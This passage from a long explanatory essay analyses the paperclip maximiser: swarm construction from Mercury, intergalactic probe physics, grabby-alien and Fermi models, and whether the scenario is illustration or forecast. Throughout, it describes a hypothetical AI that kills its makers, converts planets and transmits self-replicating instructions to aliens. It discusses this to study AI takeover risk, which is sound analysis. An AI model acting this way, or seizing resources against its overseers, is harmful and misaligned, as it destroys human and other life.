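- a third of the captured sunlight becomes usable energy on Mercury
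- a tenth of that energy goes into lifting material off the planet
- half of the material is suitable for collectors
- each batch takes five years to process and put into position.

On these assumptions, the machines dismantle Mercury in 31 years and 85 days, removing most of its mass in the last four years. The result is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate collectors around the Sun. It contains enough metal to form a shell half a millimetre thick around the Sun at Mercury's distance.

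The swarm then powers electromagnetic guns or lasers that launch the probes. Because the launchers stay behind, a probe carries fuel only for braking at the other end. The probes don't hop from star to star. They fly straight to their target galaxies, with two probes for each galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest, in case of collisions with dust. The figures are:

| Braking method | Speed | Probe mass with 30 g payload | Galaxies reachable | Energy (joules) | Launch time, 30 g payload | Launch time, 500 t payload |
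|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 0.5c | 35 t | 116 million | 1.13 × 10²⁹ | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 0.8c | 15 t | 762 million | 1.37 × 10³⁰ | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 5.27 × 10²⁹ | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 0.99c | 1 kg | 4.13 billion | 9.05 × 10²⁸ | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The launch time is how long the swarm would need if it put all its energy into the launch. The six hours in the paper's title is the launch time for the fusion case. The probes in the last row rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them down, which suits only trips to the most distant galaxies. On arrival, each replicator builds its own swarm and launches probes at the stars around it, so two or three generations of machines are enough to reach nearly every star.

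### A swarm that needs constant steering

Recent work has changed some of these figures, in both directions. The main new difficulty for the machine is upkeep. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledged that the collectors would need careful coordination to avoid collisions, but did not consider this a major difficulty. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculated that if the steering fails and the orbits in a full swarm become random, a collector can expect a collision within about one orbit. Each collision produces fragments that destroy more collectors, and the swarm is ground to dust within a year or so. *Dust to Dust* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about a swarm left to itself.

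The plan could still work despite this, because a working machine would keep steering. But it makes payload size matter even more. The swarm has to survive its own construction and then a few hours of launching if the replicators weigh 30 grams, but if they weigh 500 tonnes, it has to go without a serious failure of guidance for centuries or millennia.

The material is less of a problem than the 2013 design suggests. Armstrong and Sandberg use half of Mercury's mass for the collectors, about 1.7 × 10²³ kg. According to *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026), a full swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun could weigh as little as 2 × 10²⁰ kg, some 800 times less. The pressure of sunlight would blow away any thinner collectors.

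*Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026), which considers a swarm as a way to slow the Sun's ageing, still estimates that construction would take decades. That design needs only 1% of the Sun's power and 0.7% of Mercury's mass, although it orbits much closer to the Sun. The paper also warns that a swarm may be impossible to maintain for long.

### The edge of the reachable universe

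The machine can't reach every galaxy we can see, however good its engineering. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so light that leaves the Earth today will never catch up with galaxies beyond a certain distance. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts that distance at 16.5 billion light-years, measured by where the galaxies are now. About 20 billion galaxies lie within it, less than 5% of those in the observable universe.

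The sphere shrinks by about one light-year a year, which puts roughly three more galaxies out of reach. That is only one part in 5 billion. Ord's figures for longer delays imply that most of the sphere stays open for a very long time:

| Delay before setting out | Share of today's reachable galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
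| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |

After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group, which gravity holds together, would still be within reach. The 31 years spent on Mercury would put fewer than a hundred galaxies out of the machine's reach.

Ord's total is much larger than the 4.13 billion galaxies in the 2013 table, partly because Armstrong and Sandberg counted only bright galaxies. The two calculations also treat travel below light speed differently. In Ord's, a probe that maintains half the speed of light gets half as far as light would, about 8 billion light-years. In the 2013 design, a probe launched at 0.5c gets only about 4 billion light-years because it coasts and the expansion of space gradually slows it.

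Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculated how much farther a coasting probe could travel if it stopped along the way to speed up again. At 0.5c, one stop every billion years extends its range by 86%, and continual boosts extend it by 90%. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, continual boosts would bring nearly seven times as many galaxies within reach. The machine could gather the extra energy at each stop instead of carrying it from home.

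All these limits assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the dark energy that drives the acceleration has a constant density. If its density falls fast enough as space expands, there is no outer limit. If it rises, the expansion could eventually tear galaxies and even atoms apart, and the machine would have much less time. Ord reports that the best measurements agree with the standard model but do not rule out the alternatives.

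### Would it travel as fast as possible?

It is tempting to assume that a maximiser would always travel at the highest speed it could manage. The obvious objection is energy, which *Pulsars as natural launchers of interstellar probes* (2026) calls the primary obstacle to interstellar travel. The kinetic energy of one kilogram at speed v is

E = (γ − 1) × c², where γ = 1 ÷ √(1 − v²/c²)

At 0.5c, γ is about 1.155 and the kinetic energy per kilogram is 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules, equivalent to a 3-megatonne bomb. At 0.99c, γ is about 7.09 and the energy is 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, so nearly doubling the speed takes about 39 times the energy. Going from 0.99c to 0.999c multiplies the energy by another 3.5 but adds less than 1% to the speed.

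But saving energy is a weak reason to go slowly. In the 2013 figures, the antimatter probes at 0.99c need about two microseconds of the Sun's output for each galaxy they can reach. The fission probes at 0.5c need about fifteen, because they are so much heavier. A galaxy contains billions of stars, so a paperclip maximiser would readily use either amount of energy to reach one. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) considers the objection that a rational AI might find expansion wasteful, and answers that this depends on the AI's goals. If every paperclip counts towards the goal, expansion is about the least wasteful use of the energy.

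Braking is a bigger obstacle. A rocket has to carry the fuel it will burn later, so the starting mass rises exponentially:

starting mass = payload × e^(artanh(v/c) ÷ w)

Here w is the effective exhaust speed as a fraction of light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg use 0.04 for fission, 0.084 for fusion and 0.567 for antimatter. The term artanh(v/c) is close to v/c at low speeds but grows without limit as v approaches c. A fusion rocket needs a starting mass of 20 kg to stop a 30-gram payload from 0.5c, 13.6 tonnes from 0.8c, and more than a billion tonnes from 0.99c. A fission rocket stopping from 0.99c would outweigh Jupiter. The required mass also depends heavily on engine efficiency. The fission design assumes that engines extract 90% of the theoretical energy. At 50%, the probe would weigh about 3,500 tonnes instead of about 31.

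The best speed depends on the engine. Without antimatter or some way to brake against the target galaxy, such as a magnetic sail, a machine does better at 0.5c or 0.8c. It also does better with a small payload, and *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) notes the same preference for small, light probes on fast missions.

Dust would limit a probe's speed even if it had antimatter for fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg suppose that a probe can survive an impact as strong as a grenade blast. At 0.99c, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits that hard. They calculate that 31 probes would have to set out on the longest journeys for one to arrive, which they round up to 40. If their dust model holds at higher speeds, the same journey would take about 17,000 probes at 0.999c and about 200 billion at 0.9999c. Going from 0.999c to 0.9999c would bring less than 0.3% more galaxies within reach, so a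 maximiser would probably have little reason to do it. Shielding could raise the speed limit, but the dust estimate is also uncertain, and Armstrong and Sandberg count it, along with rocket efficiency, among the most vulnerable parts of their design.

The thin hydrogen between the stars is also a problem, because at these speeds it hits the probe as a beam of radiation and heats its front. Sandberg calculates that a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 0.997c. A long, thin probe could go faster.

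Then there is the question of when to leave. A faster probe that sets out later can overtake a slower one. Sandberg's rule is that waiting for a time d pays, over a distance L, if

L ÷ v₁ − L ÷ v₂ > d

where v₁ is the speed available now and v₂ the speed available after the wait. Over a billion light-years, an improvement from 0.80c to 0.81c saves about 15 million years, so the machine could spend almost that long on research and still arrive sooner. It would lose about 0.3% of the reachable galaxies by waiting, but the extra speed would bring nearly 4% more within range.

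Whether it would wait also depends on its time preference, meaning how much less it values a paperclip that comes later. Yudkowsky's definition of a paperclip maximiser has no discount for lateness, so arriving a million years late matters little if the paperclips then last for trillions of years. Speed matters mainly because a faster probe can reach galaxies that a slower one never will. If the machine instead valued paperclips 1% less for every year of delay, a paperclip a thousand years away would be worth about one 23,000th of a paperclip today, and other galaxies would be worth practically nothing. That machine would rush to use up the solar system and might never expand beyond it.

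Rivals are a reason to hurry, but leaving at once isn't always the fastest way to reach a distant target. Sandberg imagines two groups racing to a destination 200 light-years away. The first has 80% of the solar system's resources and leaves immediately at 0.83c, arriving in about 240 years. If the second also left immediately, it could travel at only 0.55c and would take more than 360 years. If it first spends some years gathering resources from nearby stars, it can arrive in 214 years, including the time spent gathering. To win, it must gather for at least 7 years but no more than 40. Sandberg concludes that expanding nearby first makes sense even without a rival, because the added resources allow higher speeds later.

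Copying errors are another reason for the machine to make a few long flights rather than many short hops. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of a fault that changes the machine's goal, and that nothing corrects it. If a lineage crosses a billion light-years in hops of ten light-years and copies itself once per stop, it goes through 100 million generations, and practically no descendant still makes paperclips. If it instead makes three long flights, with 82 rounds of copying at each stop, more than 99.9% of its descendants would still have the original goal. The machine could also check its copies against one another and destroy the faulty ones, but this would take time.

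Outright breakdowns can also limit the machine's spread. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes models of galactic settlement in which colonies last only a limited time and are slow to send out new probes, so expansion leaves large unvisited gaps.

The claim about maximum speed is therefore wrong as it stands. A maximiser that didn't discount the future would probably start with the nearest resources and spend a long time improving its probes. When it launched them for other galaxies, it would choose a speed close to the point where going any faster would lose more to dust and braking than it gained in extra galaxies. That speed might be 99% of the speed of light or a little more with antimatter, and about half the speed of light with fission.

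### What engineers have built so far

Physics gives fairly firm answers about the speed of light, the energy of a moving probe and, if the standard cosmology is right, the edge of the reachable universe. It is less certain whether the machines could be built. Armstrong and Sandberg say that self-replication, engineering on this scale and spacecraft near light speed are all beyond present human ability. They see no theoretical reason why any of them should be impossible, but they allow that there might be a fundamental limit on what can be automated or on how long a device can keep working.

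Small things can copy themselves from simple materials, as living cells do. Nobody has yet built a factory that does so from bare rock, and NASA's self-replicating lunar factory of 1980 was only a design. The fastest spacecraft, NASA's Parker Solar Probe, reached about 0.06% of light speed as it fell towards the Sun. Kipping thinks humanity could plausibly reach 10% of light speed in a few decades, and points to Breakthrough Starshot, a proposal to push tiny sails with lasers. That proposal leaves out the hardest part, which is stopping at the target. The paperclip story assumes a designer far better than any human engineer. Such a designer would be more likely to solve these problems, but we can't infer from that how long the building and testing would take.

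The scenario does not depend on the most ambitious estimates. A machine that never exceeded 10% of light speed could reach only a thousandth of the volume that light can, but by Ord's count that volume would still contain about 20 million galaxies. Below roughly 0.2% of light speed, the machine could not escape the Milky Way and would be limited to some 250 billion stars.

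## What such an expansion would prevent

A machine that never left the Milky Way could still use up the planets of about 250 billion stars. Doing so would destroy any life on those planets and prevent any that would have arisen in another billion years. Preventing life by taking the matter and energy it would have needed is an example of *foreclosure*, the permanent loss of a possible future.

The paperclip story contains three separate losses. The people and animals alive at the time die. Humanity loses whatever future it would have had. Life elsewhere, whether it already exists or would have evolved later, also loses its future.

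Most ways for humanity to die out would not affect life elsewhere in the universe. A pandemic that killed every human would spare many other animals, and complex life on Earth still has roughly a billion years in which another intelligent species could evolve. A paperclip maximiser would destroy life elsewhere and prevent another intelligent species from evolving on Earth, which makes it worse than human extinction alone.

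How much life a paperclip maximiser destroys beyond Earth depends on how far it can reach, not on whether it hates living things. An indifferent machine with good rockets could wipe out life in millions of galaxies. It might also be able to destroy distant life just by sending messages. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* considers an AI that transmits instructions that would lead any recipients who followed them to build a copy of it and be destroyed. The post suggests advising aliens never to run or build anything based on a message from Earth until they have somehow checked who controls the planet.

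The loss also depends on how common life is elsewhere and how often it expands. If nothing else within reach is alive or ever would be, the machine takes only dead rock and gas from the rest of the universe. If other expanders are common, they will have taken much of the space first. The machine prevents the most if life is fairly common but seldom expands.

### Grabby civilisations

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors tried to estimate how much of the universe expanding civilisations already hold. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands steadily, visibly changes the space it takes, and gives that space up only to another grabby civilisation. A paperclip maximiser would count as grabby, and no new grabby civilisation can start inside another's territory.

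Their model has three parameters: the number of hard steps on the way to a grabby civilisation, how often such civilisations arise, and how fast they expand.

A hard step is a development, perhaps the origin of life, that would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. If evolution must complete n hard steps within a time T, its chance of success is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance of success. Medical researchers use the same mathematics for cancer, which typically requires six or seven rare mutations in one cell.

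On planets where evolution completes all n hard steps, each step takes the same time on average, and so does the period left over at the end. The Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, so each of these intervals should average 5.4 ÷ (n + 1) billion years. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which gives n ≈ 12.5. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which gives n ≈ 3.9. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle value and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

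Hanson and colleagues use today's date to estimate how often grabby civilisations arise. Humanity has appeared 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, apparently outside any such civilisation's territory. If our descendants have some chance of becoming grabby within the next ten million years or so, today is a fair sample of the dates at which such civilisations begin. The inference works even if we never expand. Hanson's team compares it to standing on a strange planet, sensing that you could jump about 1.3 metres, and working out the gravity from that without jumping.

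Hanson and colleagues estimate that any expanders move at more than half the speed of light. Slower ones would leave altered regions in our sky that typically looked much larger than the full moon, and astronomers have found none.

They believe in expanders because humanity seems to be early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some 2,000 times as long. By their calculation, more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Expanders would explain why we are early, because once they have filled the universe, no civilisation like ours can arise.

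With all three parameters set, grabby civilisations now hold 40–50% of the universe. Each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet a grabby civilisation in 200 million to 2 billion years. In that case, a paperclip maximiser from Earth would run into its neighbours after taking a tiny fraction of the roughly 20 billion galaxies that light could reach.

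These figures depend on the hard-steps model. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) argues that there are substantive objections to it. If complex life could not evolve until there was enough oxygen, for instance, its late arrival is poor evidence that it was improbable. Without the hard steps, humanity no longer looks so early, and the main reason to think that the universe is already half full is gone.

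### Why there would be little warning

The lack of warning doesn't depend on hard steps. Ignoring the expansion of space, an expander that sets out from a billion light-years away at half the speed of light arrives a billion years after the light from its departure. At 0.99c, it arrives only ten million years after that light. Ten million years would be ample warning for us, but it is less than a thousandth of the age of the universe, so few civilisations would happen to arise during the gap. Nearly all would arise before the light reached them, or would never arise because the expander got there first. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes this point in the title of his blog post explaining Hanson's model, *Once we can see them, it's too late*.

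The physicist S. Jay Olson had already worked out much of this geometry in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014). He borrowed the mathematics of phase transitions, in which bubbles of a new state appear at random, grow and merge until they fill all of space. His list of possible causes of an expansion includes an accident much like the paperclip story, in which somebody switches on a self-improving AI with a primitive utility function and too few safeguards.

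In his default scenario, expanders travel at half the speed of light. On average, one appears every billion years in each unoccupied cube of space about 4.6 billion light-years on a side. By today they have taken 88% of the universe, and the change is visible from almost everywhere. An expander that sets out now ends up with about one part in 65,000 of the volume that light could still reach, because others have taken or will take the rest.

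Observers get much less warning in a faster scenario. The probes travel at 0.94c, but they take 800 million years to visibly change a place after they arrive. Space stretches during the delay, so the edge of the visible change can move outwards faster than light, although no probe does. Expanders hold 98.8% of the universe, yet observers could see them from only 2.5% of the rest.

Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, reduced the model to a few formulas. Let α be the rate at which expanders appear, v their speed as a fraction of light speed, and s a number that allows for the history of life and of the universe's expansion. The share of the universe that remains untouched is

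g = e^(−αv³s)

The expected number of expanders visible from an untouched place is

α(1 − v³)s

The 1 is for every expander whose light could have reached us, and the v³ removes those that would have arrived here themselves. If expanders hold a share h of the universe, the chance of seeing at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − h)^(1/v³ − 1)

| Share of the universe already taken | Chance of seeing an expander at 0.5c | At 0.8c | At 0.99c |
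|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 99% | 48% | 2% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 89% | 7% |

Olson is more cautious than Hanson about how full the universe is. Hanson and colleagues derive one estimate from the date of our appearance and the hard steps. Olson treats the rate α as uncertain over many orders of magnitude and mostly looks for an upper limit on it. In his 2018 paper, that limit corresponds to a universe 63% full. He concludes that we should expect to see nothing, either because expanders are rare or because they are fast.

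### What the empty sky tells us

Nobody has converted the Earth, which limits how often expanders can have arisen. Kipping calculates the limit with a model that uses only a speed, a rate and an earliest starting date. With an earliest start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, machines travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would hold half the universe by now if one galaxy in a million had ever produced one. Near the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. At either speed, if ten times as many galaxies had produced machines, they would hold 99.9% of the universe.

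Suppose that one technological civilisation had arisen in every galaxy. If more than about one in a million of them had launched even the slow machines, more than half the universe would have been taken over. But if only one galaxy in a million has ever had such a civilisation, every one of them could have launched machines. We can't tell from the empty sky which is closer to the truth. Expansion may also be harder than the physics suggests, which would protect life elsewhere without making anyone on Earth safer.

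Some people have proposed that AI itself explains the silence. Hanson introduced the term *Great Filter* for whatever very unlikely step or steps lie between dead matter and life that spreads across a galaxy. Michael Garrett, of the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics, proposes advanced AI as such a filter in a paper discussed on the website Centauri Dreams.

A paperclip maximiser is a poor explanation for the Fermi paradox, because it destroys a civilisation that might have expanded and replaces it with a machine that would. Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested in 2024 that AI might not be expansionist, but *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* argues that a machine aggressive enough to kill its makers is unlikely to remain on its home planet afterwards. *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* similarly points out that the machine would need motives that lead it both to eradicate its makers and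 to keep itself small, and fewer motives lead to both than to either one alone. The essay proposes instead that AIs tend to suppress expansion by force.

AI could still be a filter without a machine that goes on making paperclips. People might use AI to fight a war that nobody survives, or a machine might kill its makers and then set its own score to infinity and do nothing, as Menezes predicted.

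The silence may also need less explaining than people think. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, model the rates at which life arises, evolves, dies out and reaches a space age. They find that if the Earth's timeline is typical, we should expect no contact. Their model concerns life we could detect within a certain distance, so it explains missing signals better than missing maximisers, which would come to us. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that expansion may be hard to see, which would make the lack of a visible frontier weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. That may be right about modest machines, but a paperclip maximiser that had reached us would have used up the Sun's planets.

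### How observer selection weakens the inference

A maximiser would leave no observers in the places it had converted, so anyone who wonders about expanders lives where none has arrived, however full the universe is. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) describes a universe that expanders have mostly filled, in which humanity necessarily emerged in a region they hadn't reached. It adds that this scenario is in tension with the usual assumption that the universe is much the same everywhere on large scales, and that a search of distant galaxies could in principle test it.

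How much this weakens the evidence depends on how we should reason from our own existence, which philosophers have not settled. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, we should reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. Kipping points out that our existence then hardly counts against even a universe that is 99.9% full, because any observers there would also live in the gaps.

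The *self-indication assumption* treats a possible world as more probable the more observers like us it contains. Grace (2010) uses it in *SIA doomsday* to argue that much of the Great Filter lies ahead of us. If the filter comes late, more civilisations reach our stage than if it comes early, so there are more observers like us. Since we see no sign of these civilisations, something must stop them after that stage.

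Kipping reaches a different result by letting expanders remove observers. If civilisations and expanders become more common together, the number of observers in untouched places is proportional to

λe^(−kλ)

where λ is the rate at which expanders arise and k depends on their speed and the time available. When λ is small, there are few civilisations. When it is large, expanders leave few places for civilisations to arise. The number peaks when kλ = 1, with 63% of the universe taken. On this view, maximisers could help to explain the silence after all, because they would prevent most of the civilisations that might have seen them. Kipping warns that other mechanisms could suppress observers too.

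Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, also adopts the self-indication assumption. He finds that the chance of at least one visible expander is 1 − v³, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The chance is 87.5% at half the speed of light and 3% at 99% of it. Even if a search of the whole sky found nothing, his formula implies that expanders at half the speed of light would eventually fill about 95% of the universe. But he calls the self-indication assumption the weakest link, partly because it yields such definite answers from so little information.

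The empty sky is therefore good evidence that slow, visible expanders are rare, but weak evidence about those that expand at close to the speed of light. It also has little bearing on whether people will build a dangerous AI on Earth, since expanders could be rare because civilisations are rare.

### Is a universe of paperclips as bad as an empty one?

The scenario assumes that paperclips themselves are worthless, and few people would dispute that. The disagreement is about the minds that make them.

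*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that if AI killed everyone, it would leave behind an AI civilisation rather than an empty universe. Paperclip maximisers could conceivably be conscious and get satisfaction from each new paperclip. People also want arbitrary things, such as luxury watches, and we don't think that makes their satisfaction worthless. The post suggests that consciousness may arise naturally in sufficiently complex minds, since it seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans. It also argues that an AI trained on human data is unlikely to want anything as strange as paperclips. It therefore concludes that total utilitarians, who count everyone's welfare equally and add it up, have no clear reason to prefer a future that humans control.

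The AI researcher Paul Christiano took a less hopeful view in a 2018 essay. He agreed that it is worth asking which AIs would make good successors, but he thought people were too quick to compare AI to children when they could just as well compare it to companies. He imagined an "automated PepsiCo spreading throughout the universe" and pursuing its equivalent of profit. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* discusses the essay, and the post on unaligned AIs quotes it.

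A strict paperclip maximiser is a particularly poor prospect because matter used for minds can't be made into paperclips. It would keep only the minds it needed, and it would make them conscious only if that helped. Suppose it devoted one millionth of its matter to conscious minds. Over 20 billion galaxies, that would still be 20,000 galaxies' worth. But a civilisation that devoted 1% of the same matter to minds that enjoyed their lives would have 10,000 times as much. So the paperclip universe could be better than an empty one and still lose nearly everything that was possible.

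The paperclip universe could also be worse than an empty one. The machine might need vast numbers of workers and subsystems that learn from their mistakes. Animals evolved pain because it steers behaviour, and if something like pain turned out to be the most efficient way to steer these workers, the paperclip goal would give the machine no reason to avoid it. The amount of suffering could be enormous if simple programs can suffer, but there might be very little if suffering requires a complicated kind of self-awareness. Nobody knows which is true, so we can't say with confidence whether the paperclip universe would be better or worse than nothing.

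Even if the machines were happy, that would not make up for every loss. The people they killed would still be dead, and according to the post on unaligned AIs, those deaths are the main reason extinction by AI would be bad. A total utilitarian who counts the machines' welfare also has to count the lives that would have evolved on the planets the machines took.

### Would people do any better?

A human civilisation that expanded at full speed and used everything it found would prevent just as much life as the machine would. In Hanson's model, such a civilisation would be one more grabby civilisation. Hanson and colleagues write that it is "perhaps even desirable" for our descendants not to become grabby, though they add that many of the ways to avoid doing so are disasters, such as extinction.

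But people could choose to spare life where they found it, and they would give up very little by doing so. The Earth has about three millionths of the solar system's mass and receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. An expanding civilisation could leave every inhabited planet alone and still use nearly everything else. It would also have time to look carefully first, since by Ord's figures a delay of a million years would put only 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of range. A paperclip maximiser might study life if that helped it make paperclips, but it would have no reason to leave any planet alone for good.

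It would be harder to protect life that hasn't begun. Settlers couldn't easily tell which barren planets would develop life over the next two billion years, so they would have to leave a great many alone to be safe. Even if life did evolve on a protected planet, the surrounding stars would already be occupied.

The settlers might not keep to the rule, either. Hanson and colleagues argue that motives are "mostly irrelevant" over long periods, because the groups that expand most readily end up holding most of the territory. Settlers would find it difficult to coordinate across such distances, so a few who ignored the rule could outgrow those who followed it.

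If other expanders are already on their way, staying at home would spare life on nearby planets only until they arrived. A human civilisation that reached those planets first could protect them from a less careful rival, if it was strong enough to hold them.

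## What the scenario is meant to show: illustration, proof of possibility or forecast

The figures for Mercury, distant galaxies and lost planets describe what a paperclip maximiser could do if someone built one. They aren't evidence that anyone will, and many people who use the example doubt it. In debates on existential risk, writers use the story for three purposes: to illustrate that a machine can do harm without malice, to refute the idea that anything so intelligent would also be wise, and to forecast what AI will do. An objection can defeat the forecast without affecting the illustration, so it helps to know which purpose a writer has in mind.

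### Harm without malice

As an illustration, the scenario makes the modest point that a machine can destroy people as a side effect of pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with them. An AI "doesn't have to be evil" to do this, according to IFLScience's *How A Super-Intelligent AI Designed To Make Paperclips Could End Up Killing* (2026). Walsh (2026), in *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, discusses the same danger and names it after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold.

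People often do harm without malice, as when a company dams a river and kills the fish. To refute the illustration, a critic would have to show that the story depends on malice or something close to it. A column in Scientific American comes close to this when it argues that a computer that "wants" to convert the world into paperclips must have emotions. But "wants" here means only that the maximiser selects actions that lead to more paperclips, as a chess program selects moves that lead to checkmate.

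The scenario's low probability doesn't refute it as an illustration. People accept the story of Midas as a warning even though fingers can't turn bread into gold.

### A counterexample to "anything that intelligent would be wise"

Andrew Leonard, who interviewed Bostrom for Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse*, thought the paperclip machine seemed "kind of dumb". Surely, he wrote, machines so much smarter than us would learn from everything humans have written and help us prosper. In its strongest form, this is a claim about every possible case:

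For every x, if x is a superintelligence, then x is wise.

The paperclip maximiser can serve as a counterexample to the claim that any superintelligence would have goals humans find sensible. One exception is enough to disprove that claim, and the exception doesn't have to be likely. Bostrom used paperclips this way in 2003, when he wrote that a superintelligence with a single arbitrary goal seemed perfectly possible.

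The exception must still be possible, and a story can sound possible when it isn't. A novelist could write convincingly about a mathematician who discovers the largest prime number, but there is no such number. So a critic could refute the counterexample by finding a hidden contradiction between great intelligence and a trivial goal, for instance by proving the link between general intelligence and ethics that Müller and Cannon defend. Showing that engineers would never build the machine would not be enough.

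The counterexample also does not refute a weaker version of Leonard's claim, which is that an unwise superintelligence may be possible, but the ones people build will be wise. Only evidence about how people build AI can settle whether that is true.

### A forecast

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, makes a forecast. It says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It argues that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, that the goals are very likely to be the wrong ones, and that this would be lethal. The argument doesn't depend on an AI wanting paperclips. The paper also quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has called a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years a reasonable number and in April 2024 put the risk at more than 50%.

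It is hard to refute such numbers by waiting. Twenty years without a catastrophe would barely count against the 10% figure, because the forecast itself gives that result a 90% chance. Evidence about the separate steps can do much more. Suppose that a forecaster gives each of three steps an 80% chance, provided the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all three is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

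If experience with AI systems showed that the chance of wrong goals was only 10%, the result would fall to 6.4%.

Bostrom was much less definite when he spoke to Leonard. He thought superintelligence might arrive within a decade, take 80 years or possibly never come, and he said he didn't know exactly how hard it would be to control.

### From "could" to "will"

Many accounts move between these uses without telling the reader. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) begins with a forecast, attributed to Bostrom, that humanity may fall to "a superintelligence that just wants more paper clips". It then explains that he invented the example "to expose flaws in how we conceive of superintelligence". That purpose doesn't require him to expect the scenario to happen, and two paragraphs into the article, a reader can't tell whether he does. IFLScience similarly combines the point about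 malice with a headline about an AI that could kill us all.

People who worry about AI also treat a possibility as a forecast. LessWrong contributors start their entry on the thought experiment by explaining how an AI could destroy humanity, and add that nobody is likely to build one that makes paperclips. They then conclude that an AI without specifically benevolent programming "will be almost as dangerous" as a malevolent one. The example can't support that step from "could" to "will", because we can't infer from one dangerous goal how dangerous most goals are.

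RealClearBooks' *Against Safetyism* (2023) dismisses the paperclip maximiser as extreme science fiction that rests on questionable assumptions, including that a superintelligent AI "will invariably turn evil" and that nobody can contain an AI. But the paperclip machine never turns evil, because the scenario was meant to illustrate that an AI could do harm without malice. Questioning whether an AI could be contained is a fair challenge to the forecast, which does assume that it couldn't, but has no bearing on whether harm requires malice.

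Both sides can gain from the confusion. An advocate who can't show that the scenario is likely may say the story is only an illustration, and later go back to demanding action as though it were a forecast. A critic may show that the paperclip machine is improbable and conclude that nobody needs to worry about AI.

### A thousand arbitrary goals

On the *literal reading*, the scenario is a forecast about an AI whose goal really is to make paperclips. On the *representative reading*, it stands for any powerful AI with a goal that leaves humans out. Leonard used the representative reading when he wrote in Salon that "it could be anything".

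The literal reading can be very improbable when the representative one isn't. Suppose that there are a thousand equally arbitrary goals, and that each has a 0.01% chance of being the goal of an AI that wipes out humanity. Suppose also that these outcomes are mutually exclusive, so that no more than one can happen. The chance that one of them happens is

1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1

or 10%. Someone who predicts that no AI will kill us for paperclips has a 99.99% chance of being right, but has dealt with only a thousandth of the danger.

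It is reasonable to treat the outcomes as exclusive, because humanity can die out only once. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, which is close to the 10% for exclusive outcomes. If they could only happen all together, the chance would be 0.01%.

The main weakness of the sum is the 0.01% figure. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and one certain winner, each ticket has a 0.1% chance because the chances must total 100%, but nobody knows the total for AI goals. If the whole class has only a 0.1% chance of destroying us, each of the thousand goals has an average chance of one in a million, and adding them up gives 0.1% again. A longer list doesn't raise that total. Counting steel and plastic paperclips as separate goals makes 1,001, but it only divides the chance that paperclips had before.

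The class therefore needs its own evidence about how AI systems acquire goals and whether those goals leave people out. According to AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), the classic arguments treat an AI's final goal as a random draw from all possible goals, relatively few of which are compatible with human survival. That would make the total far higher than 10%. But a language model learns largely by imitating human writing, so its goals may turn out roughly human, in which case each of the thousand arbitrary goals would have much less than a 0.01% chance. AI Frontiers also warns that developers now reward models for reaching correct answers as well as for imitation, which could make their goals less human. The thought experiment can't settle these questions, because they depend on how AI systems are trained.

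Vivid details make an outcome easier to picture, but they can't make it more probable. "An AI kills everyone to make paperclips" is at most as probable as "an AI kills everyone", since it is only one of the ways that could happen. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who examined the classic AI risk arguments closely, thought that most of them relied on toy thought experiments and on fuzzy concepts such as "optimisation power", and that it wasn't clear we should treat these as strong evidence (Future of Humanity Institute, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*). He found some newer arguments plausible, but fragile because nobody had yet set them out at length.

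### Do far-fetched cases prove anything?

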